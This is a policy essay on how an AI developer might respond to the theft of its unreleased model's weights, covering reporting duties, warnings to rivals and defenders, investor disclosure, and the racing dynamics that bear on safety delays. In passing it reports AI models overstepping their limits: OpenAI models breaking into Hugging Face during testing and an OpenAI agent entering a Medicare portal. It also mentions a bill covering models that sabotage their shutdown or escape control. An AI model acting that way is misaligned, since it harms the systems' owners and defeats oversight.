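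Two earlier bills would have required developers to report a theft of model weights that increased the risk of critical harm, even if no one had been injured. They were California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025. Both states dropped this provision from the laws they finally adopted.

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that developers should have to report the theft of a model even if it has caused no harm. They examined whether OpenAI had to report its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and concluded that it arguably did not under the California, New York and Illinois laws, which share one definition of a reportable incident. Three of the four kinds of incident in that definition require actual harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its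 developer, but only when several disputed conditions hold at once. They point out that if developers must report only after deaths, the government learns little that it would not learn anyway. They propose a short notice first and the details later, so that reporting does not slow the emergency work.

One objection to telling the state is that its emergency office can do very little about a foreign intelligence service, and that each extra recipient is another place secrets can leak from. California's law partly addresses this. The state can pass reports to the federal government, but must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets and national security, and it does not have to release reports under its public records law. A report also contains only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Sending one therefore has little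 downside, but it also has little value unless federal officials read it.

The White House accord of September 2026 creates no duty to report a theft. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls on models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that hears from all of them. The auditor and the committee would probably learn of a theft, but nothing in these layers provides for telling the government. *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that in December the companies agreed to hire auditors by the end of the month and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

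The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would not fill the gap. It would require reports of incidents that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage, and of models that sabotage their own shutdown, hide their actions or escape control. Theft by a person isn't among the reportable events listed in *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account by the education company DeepLearning.AI.

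### Other developers

Some of the company's rivals may need to know most urgently, even though it will least want to tell them. An intruder who can steal one developer's weights has probably tried the others, perhaps through a shared supplier.

The best-known example of what such a warning can uncover comes from FireEye, an American security company. In December 2020 it announced that a state had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. Its staff traced the intrusion to a tampered update of SolarWinds network software and disclosed this on December 13, five days after the first announcement. About 18,000 organisations had installed the update, and the intruders had used it to get into several US government departments. Most of these victims found out because FireEye had investigated its own loss and told others what it found.

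A developer can limit what rivals learn by telling them how the intruder got in but not what the model can do. Rivals need to know the method of intrusion to check their own systems. Details of the model's capabilities would show them how far ahead the company is, and perhaps prompt them to work faster. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, has had an agreement for sharing information about threats and vulnerabilities since 2025. Competition law isn't much of an obstacle, since American antitrust authorities said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, but that assurance wouldn't cover an exchange about release dates.

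Even if a warning gives only technical details of the intrusion, rivals will probably guess that something was stolen. If the nearest rival is a month behind, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, it may respond by speeding up. That is a serious drawback, but without a warning the same thief could take the rival's model too.

### People who defend likely targets

If the stolen model is good at hacking, the people best placed to reduce the harm are those who write widely used software and those who run banks, power grids and hospitals. Two earlier thefts of hacking tools show how a warning can help them.

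The NSA lost control of a set of tools that included EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA material in August 2016. Nakashima and Timberg reported in *NSA officials worried about the day its potent hacking tool would get loose* (The Washington Post, 2017) that the agency had used EternalBlue for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw after learning of the theft. Microsoft released a fix on March 14, 2017, without saying who had reported the flaw. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on April 14. On May 12, WannaCry, a ransomware program built on EternalBlue, spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted hospitals across England.

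The NSA's private warning let Microsoft release a fix a month before the tool became public, and machines with the fix were safe from that route of attack. But many organisations had not installed it. Microsoft had rated the fix critical, but its customers might have installed it sooner had they known that someone had stolen a working attack from an intelligence agency. By keeping the theft secret for another few weeks, the NSA lost much of the benefit of its early warning.

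FireEye disclosed the theft of its tools and, in the same announcement, published more than 300 countermeasures, mostly rules that let security software recognise the stolen tools. It also listed the known flaws the tools exploited so that customers could fix those first. It did not publish the tools. It had seen no evidence that anyone had used them, and said it didn't know whether the thief meant to use them or make them public.

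FireEye's approach is harder to apply to a stolen AI model. The company's tools were fixed programs that left recognisable traces, whereas a model can write a new attack each time. None of the tools relied on flaws unknown to the software's makers. The nearest equivalent is for the developer to use its own copy of the model to search widely used software for flaws and report them to the people who can fix them. The thief has the same model and would probably find many of the same flaws, so this can get some of them fixed before the thief exploits them. The developer can also tell defenders which kinds of attack the model can complete, how quickly, and which ordinary precautions stop it. If the danger is biological, the developer can warn companies that make DNA to order, so that they can screen orders more strictly.

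All of this depends on tests that the developer may not have finished. The most relevant ones measure the model without its safeguards, because a thief can remove them, and there is a stronger case for running these first after a theft than any other tests. OpenAI was running such a test when its models broke into Hugging Face. It had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking so that it could estimate the models' maximum ability. As that incident showed, these tests are dangerous to run, but a developer that drops them to save time will have little specific to tell defenders.

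Defenders may need access to capable models as well as a warning. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the July attack with leading commercial models, the models' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained real attack commands. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with public weights, on their own computers, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted defenders, a form of limited release.

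The more people the company tells, the sooner the news gets out, so it makes sense to start with software makers, who are few and used to keeping unfixed flaws secret, and to tell the operators of likely targets once they have something to install or switch off. The June 2026 executive order also set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, according to the summary in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026). This might let a developer reach many defenders without contacting each one. The worry that describing the model's strengths would help the thief is a weaker reason for secrecy, since the thief can test the model directly.

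### Investors

Investors can respond to a theft only by selling their shares or pressing for new management, but American law gives them some of the earliest news of it. Since December 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required listed companies to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide "without unreasonable delay". In 2025 five banking associations asked the SEC to repeal the rule, arguing partly that early disclosure can help attackers.

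The rule covers unauthorised access to any information in systems that the company owns or uses, even if no injury results, so the theft of weights clearly counts as an incident. Whether the theft is material is a matter of judgment. A company could argue that it is not, because it still has its model and all its customers, but this would be hard to defend if the stolen model was its next flagship.

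A filing has to describe the incident's nature, scope, timing and likely effects, but it can leave out technical details that would hinder the response. Filings are public, so the thief can read them as soon as investors can.

A company's main way to delay disclosure is through the government. If the US Attorney General decides that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, and tells the SEC so in writing, the company can wait up to 30 days, then another 30, and in extraordinary cases 60 more. The FBI handles these requests and has told companies that it won't process one unless it arrives immediately after the company decides that the incident is material. A company that hasn't yet spoken to the FBI is unlikely to meet that deadline, so calling early is in its own interest.

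The rule applies to companies such as Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent. A developer whose shares don't trade publicly has no such duty, and can tell its main investors privately or not at all.

### The deadlines applied to one theft

Suppose on Wednesday, January 13, 2027, a publicly traded developer in California finds that someone has copied its unreleased model. The company has signed the EU Code and the White House accord. On January 19 it decides the theft is material. On March 2 investigators tell it that someone used the stolen model to attack a hospital, and that a patient died.

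| Date in 2027 | Event or deadline | Whom the company must tell |
|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Company discovers the theft | Nobody yet |
| January 16 | 72 hours after discovery | Nobody, because New York's law needs an injury |
| January 18 | EU deadline of five days | The EU's AI Office |
| January 25 | Four business days after the decision on materiality | Investors, and so the public, unless the Attorney General allows a delay |
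| January 28 | 15 days after discovery | Nobody, because California's law needs an injury |
| February 15 | Four weeks after the first EU report | The AI Office, with an update |
| March 2 | Company learns of the death | Nobody yet |
| March 3 | 24 hours | A law enforcement or public safety agency, if more deaths or serious injuries are imminent |
| March 5 | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
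| March 12 | EU deadline of ten days for a death | The AI Office |
| March 17 | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |

If the attack caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure, the EU deadline would be March 4. If CISA's rule took effect before the theft and covered the company, it would have to notify CISA by January 16. With every available delay, the company could file its disclosure to investors as late as May 25.

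The company owes no report to any American security agency for the first seven weeks. By then it has already told the EU and, unless it got a delay, disclosed the theft in a public stock market filing. California and New York receive reports only after the death, too late to help the patient. Nobody designed this order, but if a company only followed the rules, the people who could act on the news would be the last to hear it, or would never hear it.

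### The public

The public can't do much to limit the damage from a stolen model, but it can demand answers from the company and the government. Outside experts can also spot things that the company missed. Arnold and Llerena write that such experts, including employees of rival companies, were invaluable in analysing the Hugging Face break-in. But if the company announces the theft, the thief learns that the company has noticed, and every other government learns that a rival may now hold a very capable model.

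The company may not get to choose when the theft becomes public. The press revealed the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and the group responsible apparently talked freely to reporters. An intelligence service won't be as open, but employees, contractors and officials might talk.

A long delay can also do more damage than the incident itself. An OpenAI agent got into an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). This was a break-in by a model, not a theft of weights, but it is the closest evidence of how a government reacts when an AI company tells it months late. A government would presumably react more strongly to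 late news of a theft that mattered to national security.

The Hugging Face disclosures were much quicker. Hugging Face published its account on July 16, within days of detecting the intruder and before it knew which model had carried out the attack or whether customers had lost data. It had already closed the hole, replaced the stolen credentials and gone to the police. It told users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity. On July 21 OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling the incident "unprecedented". OpenAI labelled its findings preliminary and added to them on July 28 and 29. It had told the software's maker about the flaw its models had exploited, was contacting the owners of other accounts the models had used, and had brought in the research organisations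 METR and Redwood Research to assess the models' behaviour.

If Arnold and Llerena are right, the state AI laws did not force OpenAI to make this disclosure. But the disclosure is weak evidence that voluntary disclosure works, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and was investigating it, which put OpenAI at some risk of exposure. A developer whose own weights are stolen has no counterpart to Hugging Face, because the thief is the only other party that knows about the theft.

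The way Anthropic and OpenAI handled a different dangerous secret on December 5, 2026 would suit a theft fairly well. While testing unreleased models, each had found mathematical weaknesses in cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, according to *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They named no algorithms and withheld their methods, but they gave the public something to act on by bringing forward their own move to newer encryption standards. Three days earlier, the NSA had urged the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US had briefed, then confirmed the discovery, so people did not have to rely on the companies' word alone (The Record, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat*, 2026).

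Anthropic and OpenAI could withhold their methods because, as far as anyone knew, no attacker had them. But after a theft the attacker has the model, so keeping its abilities secret from defenders mainly protects the company's position against its rivals. The details worth withholding are those that would help a second thief, such as how the first one got in, if other companies still have the same weakness.

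A public statement about a theft could therefore be short. It would give the date, confirm that someone copied the weights of an unreleased model, and describe in general terms what the model can do and what defenders should change. It would also separate what the company knows from what it is still checking, and say when the next update will come. Fireworks AI's first bulletin would have been more accurate, though less comforting, if it had said that the company didn't know yet and would report again in a week, instead of giving the all-clear.

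## Whether to speed up the next model

A developer that wants its lead back can try to finish its next model sooner. It can rent more chips, move staff and computing power from products or safety work to training, or start the next training run before it has finished checking the last model. Renting chips costs only money, while the other two can take time and people away from safety. Whether the extra speed is worth these drawbacks depends mostly on how much of its lead the developer still has after the theft, which it can roughly estimate.

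### Estimating the lead that remains

In this illustrative example, a rival would need six months to build a model as good as the developer's newest one. It steals that model instead and takes two months to get the copy running. Using the copy, it then does research at half the developer's speed, mainly because it has fewer chips. The developer carries on as before. A real company would use its own numbers.

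The theft immediately cuts the developer's lead from six months to two, the time the rival needs to set up the stolen model. During those two months the developer does work that would take the rival four months to repeat, so the lead is four months when the copy starts running. Over the next three months the rival does half as much work as the developer. The developer is then three and a half months of work ahead, which the rival would need seven months to do, so the lead is seven months.

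At these speeds, the lead grows by a month for each month of normal work and shrinks by a month for each month the developer makes no progress. Suppose the developer stops all work on better models for six weeks of testing, starting on the day the stolen copy starts running.

| Time since the theft | Lead if the developer keeps working | Lead if it stops for six weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Day of the theft | 2 months | 2 months |
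| 2 months (copy runs) | 4 months | 4 months |
| 3.5 months (stop ends) | 5.5 months | 2.5 months |
| 5 months | 7 months | 4 months |

By month five, the stop has shortened the developer's lead by three months. That is a large loss, but the rival never catches up, and the lead starts growing again as soon as the developer resumes work.

People often measure a lead by how long ago the developer had what the rival has now, as *AI 2027* does. By that measure, the rival in the example is two months behind when the copy runs, not four. The table instead measures how long the developer could pause progress before the rival caught up, which is what the developer needs to know when it plans a testing delay.

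### Changing one assumption at a time

| What changes | Lead when the copy runs | Lead three months later | Same, with a six-week stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 months | 7 months | 4 months |
| The copy takes one month to get running | 2 months | 5 months | 2 months |
| The copy takes four months to get running | 8 months | 11 months | 8 months |
| The rival works at a quarter of the developer's speed | 8 months | 17 months | 11 months |
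| The rival works as fast as the developer | 2 months | 2 months | 2 weeks |
| The rival was three months behind before the theft | 4 months | 7 months | 4 months |

The rival's speed matters most. If the rival works as fast as the developer, a six-week stop uses up nearly all of the developer's lead, and the developer never regains it. If the rival works faster, as Aschenbrenner fears it might, the developer eventually loses its lead even without a stop, and speeding up only delays the loss.

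The original lead does not affect the result, as the last row shows. A developer that was six months ahead loses four months of its lead on the day of the theft, and one that was three months ahead loses only one, but both are then two months ahead. So a company that was barely ahead has less reason to panic about a theft than its managers will probably think.

The stolen model may speed up research very little. The leads in the table don't change in that case, because both sides have the model and its effects cancel out. But the lead the developer would have had without the theft depends on how much the model helps. If it helps little, the rival would have worked at half the developer's speed anyway, and by month five the lead would have been 11 months instead of 7. The theft has shortened the lead by four months, which is the time it saved the thief. If the model doubles the research speed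 of anyone who has it, the rival would have worked at a quarter of the developer's speed without it, and the lead would have reached 21 months, so the theft has shortened it by 14. A developer whose model helps little has suffered a one-off loss, and it also has less to gain from racing, since the next model is less likely to give anyone a large lead.

Current models are probably somewhere between the two cases. Fortune (2026) reports that Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase, and that engineers there ship about eight times as much code per quarter as they did before 2025. Research doesn't go eight times faster, because people still have to choose the experiments and the experiments still need chips. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic has said it meets its own threshold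 for AI dramatically speeding up its research.

### How far ahead the United States is

Most current estimates put American AI six to nine months ahead of Chinese AI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in an April 2026 evaluation. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, gave a range of six to nine months in June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. Dan Wang gave the same range in November in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge* (Volz and Metz, 2026) reports that Western experts generally say around six months.

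Two recent figures for the gap between Chinese and US models look very different. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, puts the gap in performance at about 3%, the lowest on record. A percentage doesn't convert easily into months, because the last few points on a test can take much longer to gain than the first few. 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, notes that the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The firm revised its index in late October, adding realistic software and research tasks and more questions that it doesn't publish. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the old version and ranks twelfth on the new one.

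Much of the disagreement probably comes from the kind of test used. *How far behind are open models?* compares models with public weights, many of them Chinese, with the best closed models on 17 benchmarks. The open models are 4 to 6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, because developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not. The American lead is therefore probably towards the top of the usual range or a little above it.

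The gap also depends on the ability being measured. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have been only four months behind the best closed ones on its overall index since January 2026. For cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate six to seven months. A developer worried about what a thief could do with a stolen model should look at the gap for the relevant ability, which is AI research when the developer is deciding whether to race.

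These figures compare released models. An unreleased model's lead is longer by the number of months its developer has held it back, but the rival may also have unreleased models. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China may well have very good private models and that it would be arrogant to assume otherwise. So a company whose unreleased model has just been stolen can't determine its lead from a public ranking, and should probably treat any estimate as uncertain by several months in either direction.

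The American lead has stayed near seven months since 2023, so Chinese developers have moved about as fast as American ones, which is the most worrying case in the second table. But followers can copy, and the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concludes that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee has a reason to stress this because it wants tougher rules on extraction, but the three US agencies that warned of industrial-scale distillation in September described the same practice. A thief that holds the developer's newest model has nothing better to copy, so it must do original research to go further. Wang estimates that America has roughly seven times China's computing capacity. Half speed therefore seems a reasonable guess for a Chinese thief, and it may be too high.

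### What a delay has cost a real company

The six-week stop in the example is close to a worst case, because it halts all work on better models. Real delays are narrower. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. According to the paragraph quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay is mainly meant to improve the security of the next model's weights and the quality of its alignment. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it.

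The company chose security over speed, a choice that a company would also face after a theft, though it was not responding to one. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. He and Amodei can both be right, because Amodei is comparing companies whose products come out a few months apart, where six weeks could decide who has the best one, while Lifland is asking when AI becomes dangerous. The delay could have little effect on that date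 because research on better methods continues in the meantime, and the chips that would have trained the new AI model can presumably run experiments instead.

In the worked example, a six-week delay would take three months off the lead if all work stopped, but only four to six days if the company lost two or three days of progress. A company deciding whether it has time to finish its tests should therefore first ask which work has to wait for them.

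Anthropic also adopted a second delay, as an experiment. After training any model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model for research aimed at improving later models. Lifland estimates that this wait would slow AI progress more than the six-week delay. The effect is larger because researchers go without the best tool each time there is a new one. If a company kept to the 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, the full automation of that research would come about two weeks later, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants to see in law would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

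If a thief needs two months to get its copy running, a 14-day wait before the developer uses the model gives the thief no head start, even though the thief won't follow the same rule. A 90-day wait would be harder to defend, because the thief would be using the model for research before the developer did.

Lifland's figures are medians of wide distributions from one group's model, so they are better for comparing kinds of delay than for making predictions. It is also hard to tell how much Anthropic gave up. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had just finished pretraining models that it would have spent the next weeks refining anyway. But the pretraining delay was only part of what it gave up. Constantin reports that Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve, had already moved dozens of technical staff from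 capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others.

### Why a smaller lead buys less safety

The formal argument comes from a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI, and the first to finish takes everything. Each team has a capability drawn at random from a range and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The probability of a disaster is 1 minus the winner's safety level, so a winner that skipped all safety work always causes one.

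A team's payoff is 1 if it wins without a disaster, 1 − *e* if another team does, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever wins. Here *e* is the enmity between the teams. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can let it win, which is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the second team, or cut its own safety to just below *s* − *d* and win, which is worth almost *s* − *d*. It prefers to let the leader win as long as *s* is no more than *d*/*e*. The leader can therefore win with a safety level of up to its advantage divided by the enmity, with a maximum of 1. If its advantage is no greater than the enmity, halving the advantage halves that limit.

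Suppose all the safety work takes four months and enmity is at its maximum. In the worked example, the developer was three months of its own work ahead before the theft (six months for a rival at half speed), so it could do three quarters of the safety work. Once the copy is running, the developer is only two months of work ahead and could do half. If enmity were 0.5, it could do all of the work in both cases, and the theft would make no difference. The argument that a theft forces a developer to cut safety therefore depends on how much each side hates to lose, as well as on the lead.

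In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model, more enmity between teams also raises the risk of disaster, extra teams can raise it, and the risk is higher when cutting corners matters more to winning than skill does. They also found, to their surprise, that information about capabilities can raise the risk. With two teams at maximum enmity and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capability, even its own, because both choose full safety. The risk is one in three if each team knows only its own capability, and about 42% if both know both. A team that knows the race is close can see that a small cut in safety might win it, while a team that knows nothing can't tell whether a cut would help.

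Openness about capabilities does not always raise the risk. With enmity of 0.5 and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is about 56% when each team knows only its own position and 42% when both know everything. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023) that the effect of information depends on how decisive an advantage is. The intuition is that everyone has a reason to cut corners when they learn the race is close, but when they learn the gap is wide, the leader has less need to rush and the laggard has little to gain by taking risks.

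### What a theft does to these models

A theft reduces the leading developer's advantage and probably increases enmity between it and the thief. Both changes give the developer reason to take fewer safety precautions. A theft also reveals information, most of which makes the race more dangerous. The thief can test the developer's best model and learn exactly how good it is. Once the developer discovers the theft, it knows that the thief has a model at least that good, so both sides know that the race is close.

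Discovering the theft gives a developer a new reason to cut its safety work, but it also gives it a reason to fix its security, so it is still worth looking for thefts. This suggests that managers should be careful how they pass on the news inside the company. Staff will feel more pressure to rush if they hear "they have our model" than if they hear "they have our model, will need about two months to run it, and will probably be slower than us after that".

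American rivals may matter more than the thief, as in the AI Futures Project's later scenario, because in the race model only the nearest competitor limits how much safety work the leader can do. If an American rival is one month of work behind, the leader already has time for only a quarter of the safety work in the four-month example. A foreign thief that ends up two months behind doesn't reduce that amount. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so this could well be the real situation.

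The race models fit a theft badly. They have each team choose its safety level once, but a real company can revise its choice every week as its lead recovers. They count only the winner's safety, but after a theft the loser is running the same AI model without safeguards and could cause a disaster without winning. They also give the whole prize to one team, which is true of AI only if the winner can stop everyone else.

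The most serious problem with these models is that they leave out how a team's speed helps a rival that can steal its results.

### Security before speed

In the worked example, the developer's lead is seven months by month five. If the thief then copies the developer's newest model, the lead falls back to two months. If the developer had worked 25% faster since the first theft, its lead would have been nine and a half months, but a second theft would still cut it to two and would give the thief a better model than if the developer had not sped up.

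By a rough calculation, a complete six-week stop to improve security leaves a lead of four months at month five, compared with seven months without a stop. Even if the stop were certain to prevent a second theft, it would be worthwhile only if that theft was otherwise more than 60% likely. A delay like Anthropic's, which shortens the lead by less than a week, would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a second theft by about four percentage points. These figures count only the lead, and including the harm a thief could do with a second model would strengthen the case for delay. So the sensible response is usually to hold back the next large model, which a thief would want most, and continue the rest of the research.

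A company can fix many security problems in six weeks, though not enough to be safe from a capable state, which Dean estimated would take about twelve months of top-priority government effort. Constantin reports that Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The count is little evidence of how serious they were, but it suggests that even a company that takes security seriously can have a lot of ordinary repair work to do. A company whose model was stolen also knows, as Anthropic did not, that at least one way into its systems works, and it would be reckless to start training a more valuable model before finding it.

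Security staff and safety testers are mostly different people, so the developer can improve security while it continues safety testing. Testing therefore adds less delay than it appears to, because some of that time would have been needed for security alone.

### Help from the government

The developer's lead depends on the ratio of its speed to the thief's, so slowing the thief works as well as speeding up the developer. In the worked example, the lead at month five is nine and a half months whether the thief becomes a fifth slower or the developer a quarter faster. The developer can't slow the thief on its own, but a government can try, and doing so doesn't require skipping any tests.

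Controls on chip sales are the main tool for restraining a rival that has stolen a model. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes Amodei's reply to people who say that China makes caution impossible. Amodei argues that the US has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and he backs three bills on chips and AI. Mowshowitz agrees with all of this, though he is otherwise critical of Amodei's essay. However, controls on sales mostly affect chips that a rival has yet to buy, and a thief starts with the chips it has, so the controls would do little in the first two months and more over the following year.

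A government could also reduce the pressure from domestic competitors by making every American company wait. Amodei proposes a 60-to-90-day waiting period for all of them, which would let a company whose model was stolen spend the time testing without falling behind its American rivals. It would lose ground only to the thief, and a qualified agency could consider that when setting the length of the wait.

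### Agreement with rivals

Without a law, companies would have to agree among themselves, and few would want to move first. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports Anthropic's view that a pause by one company would change which company was ahead and little else. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that preceded the one announcing the delay, warned that some useful kinds of coordination among companies in democratic countries are legally difficult and will need government support.

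Coordination with China is harder still, and people who worry about AI disagree over whether it is necessary. Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment. He considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Lifland thinks getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown, and that the US lead is far too short for America to do this alone. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. He would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then go as slowly as possible without losing.

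If Lifland is right, a company whose model has been stolen gains very little safety by racing to extend a four-month lead to seven months, since both are far too short. If Amodei is right, a few well-used months are valuable, and the company would waste them by using them to go faster. The case for racing is strongest for someone who thinks the remaining safety problems are small and a Chinese lead would be a disaster, and that person needs to be confident about both.

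A US-China deal on the pace of AI was unlikely even without a theft. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Volz and Metz reported deep mutual suspicion and low expectations of any serious accord. A theft would deepen that suspicion, but it would also leave both countries with the same model, with the same faults, and so with at least one narrow thing to discuss. Lifland also wants a pause partly to signal to China that the US is serious. A pause right after a theft would be an unusually convincing signal because it would require an unusually large sacrifice, but American politicians would also be least willing to agree to one then.

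## Whether to release the model early

A developer that decides against racing can still release its existing model early. This brings in revenue sooner, leaves the thief fewer potential customers, and gives network defenders an ability the thief already has. The value of these benefits depends mostly on what the thief is doing with its copy.

### A thief that wants customers

Banerjee briefly argues that a thief would normally struggle to profit from selling access to a stolen model, because a state such as Russia has neither the chips nor the scale to match OpenAI on price. He allows one exception, an unreleased model with unusually good performance for its price. Even then, he assumes that the company would release its best model and that its scale would let it undercut the thief. In a footnote, he wonders whether corporate bureaucracy might slow the company down.

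Anthropic's prices fit his argument. In April 2026 Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to Claude Mythos Preview and $125 per million returned, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists prices of $8 and $40 for the newer model, released in November. A thief who copied Mythos Preview in April and matched Anthropic's price would have been charging about three times as much for a worse model by November, unless they had cut their costs, and so their price, just as fast.

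Running a public service on the stolen model would also expose the thief to detection. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train a model to react to a secret passphrase and then try the phrase on any suspicious service. Further training may remove such reactions, but a thief can't be sure that it has removed them all. If the thief is a state, it also has diplomatic reasons not to advertise the theft.

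So a thief probably won't compete openly for the company's customers. It could instead sell to buyers the company won't serve. Criminals would pay for a model without safeguards, and a foreign government might pay for a copy that no American company can monitor or switch off. Banerjee imagines other states paying $100 million or more for the weights, though he doubts a stolen model would be worth that much if models with public weights are only a couple of months behind. An early release might lower that price a little, but it wouldn't give these buyers a model free of safeguards or company control.

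### A thief that sells nothing

Banerjee's argument is weak when the thief uses the model in secret, and Banerjee thinks secret use is the main reason to steal an unreleased model. His example is a model that makes AI research five times faster, which a lagging country could use to overtake the leader. Selling the same model to the public would not slow the thief's research or take away customers, because the thief has none.

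Releasing early could still protect revenue by giving the company more time as the only seller. The company in the earlier example planned to sell its model from April, and its nearest rival would need until September to match it, so it expects five months as the only seller. If the rival steals the model, trains its own model on the stolen model's answers and sells the result as its own work from June, the company has only two months. Launching in February would give it four. This gain depends on the rival eventually selling such a model.

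The best reason to release the model early is to help people defend against attacks. Until the company releases it, the thief can use the model to search for flaws in a hospital's software and the hospital can't. But only defenders need access for this purpose, and the company can give it to them without releasing the model to everyone.

### What a release adds

Releasing the model doesn't take away the thief's copy, but it ends the thief's exclusive advantage by giving many other people the same ability. Some of them will misuse it. Safeguards on the released model still matter if the thief is an intelligence service that keeps its copy to itself, because a careless release would turn one dangerous user into thousands. They would matter much less if the thief were about to give the model to any criminal who asked.

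A hurried launch is also more likely to skimp on safeguards than on anything else. Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough to release a model like Mythos Preview to everyone. One week later it released Claude Fable 5, a version of such a model for the general public. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) explains that the release relied on blocking some high-risk requests about hacking and biology and passing them to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

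In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the American and British governments and outside firms spent thousands of hours trying to get past the safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a method that worked broadly, though Anthropic accepted that somebody probably would one day. Many users complained that the filters blocked too much. A developer that launches two months early would probably have to choose between weaker filters and filters that block even more legitimate work.

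A thief with the weights can study the released model's safeguards on its own computers, so the developer should expect those safeguards to fail sooner than usual.

### Rivals who didn't steal anything

Once a model is on sale, other developers can distil it. In a September warning, US agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models through millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. The agencies wrote that distillation was the core of these companies' development strategy. Moonshot alone allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5. eSecurity Planet reports that Anthropic had counted 16 million such exchanges through 24,000 accounts by February.

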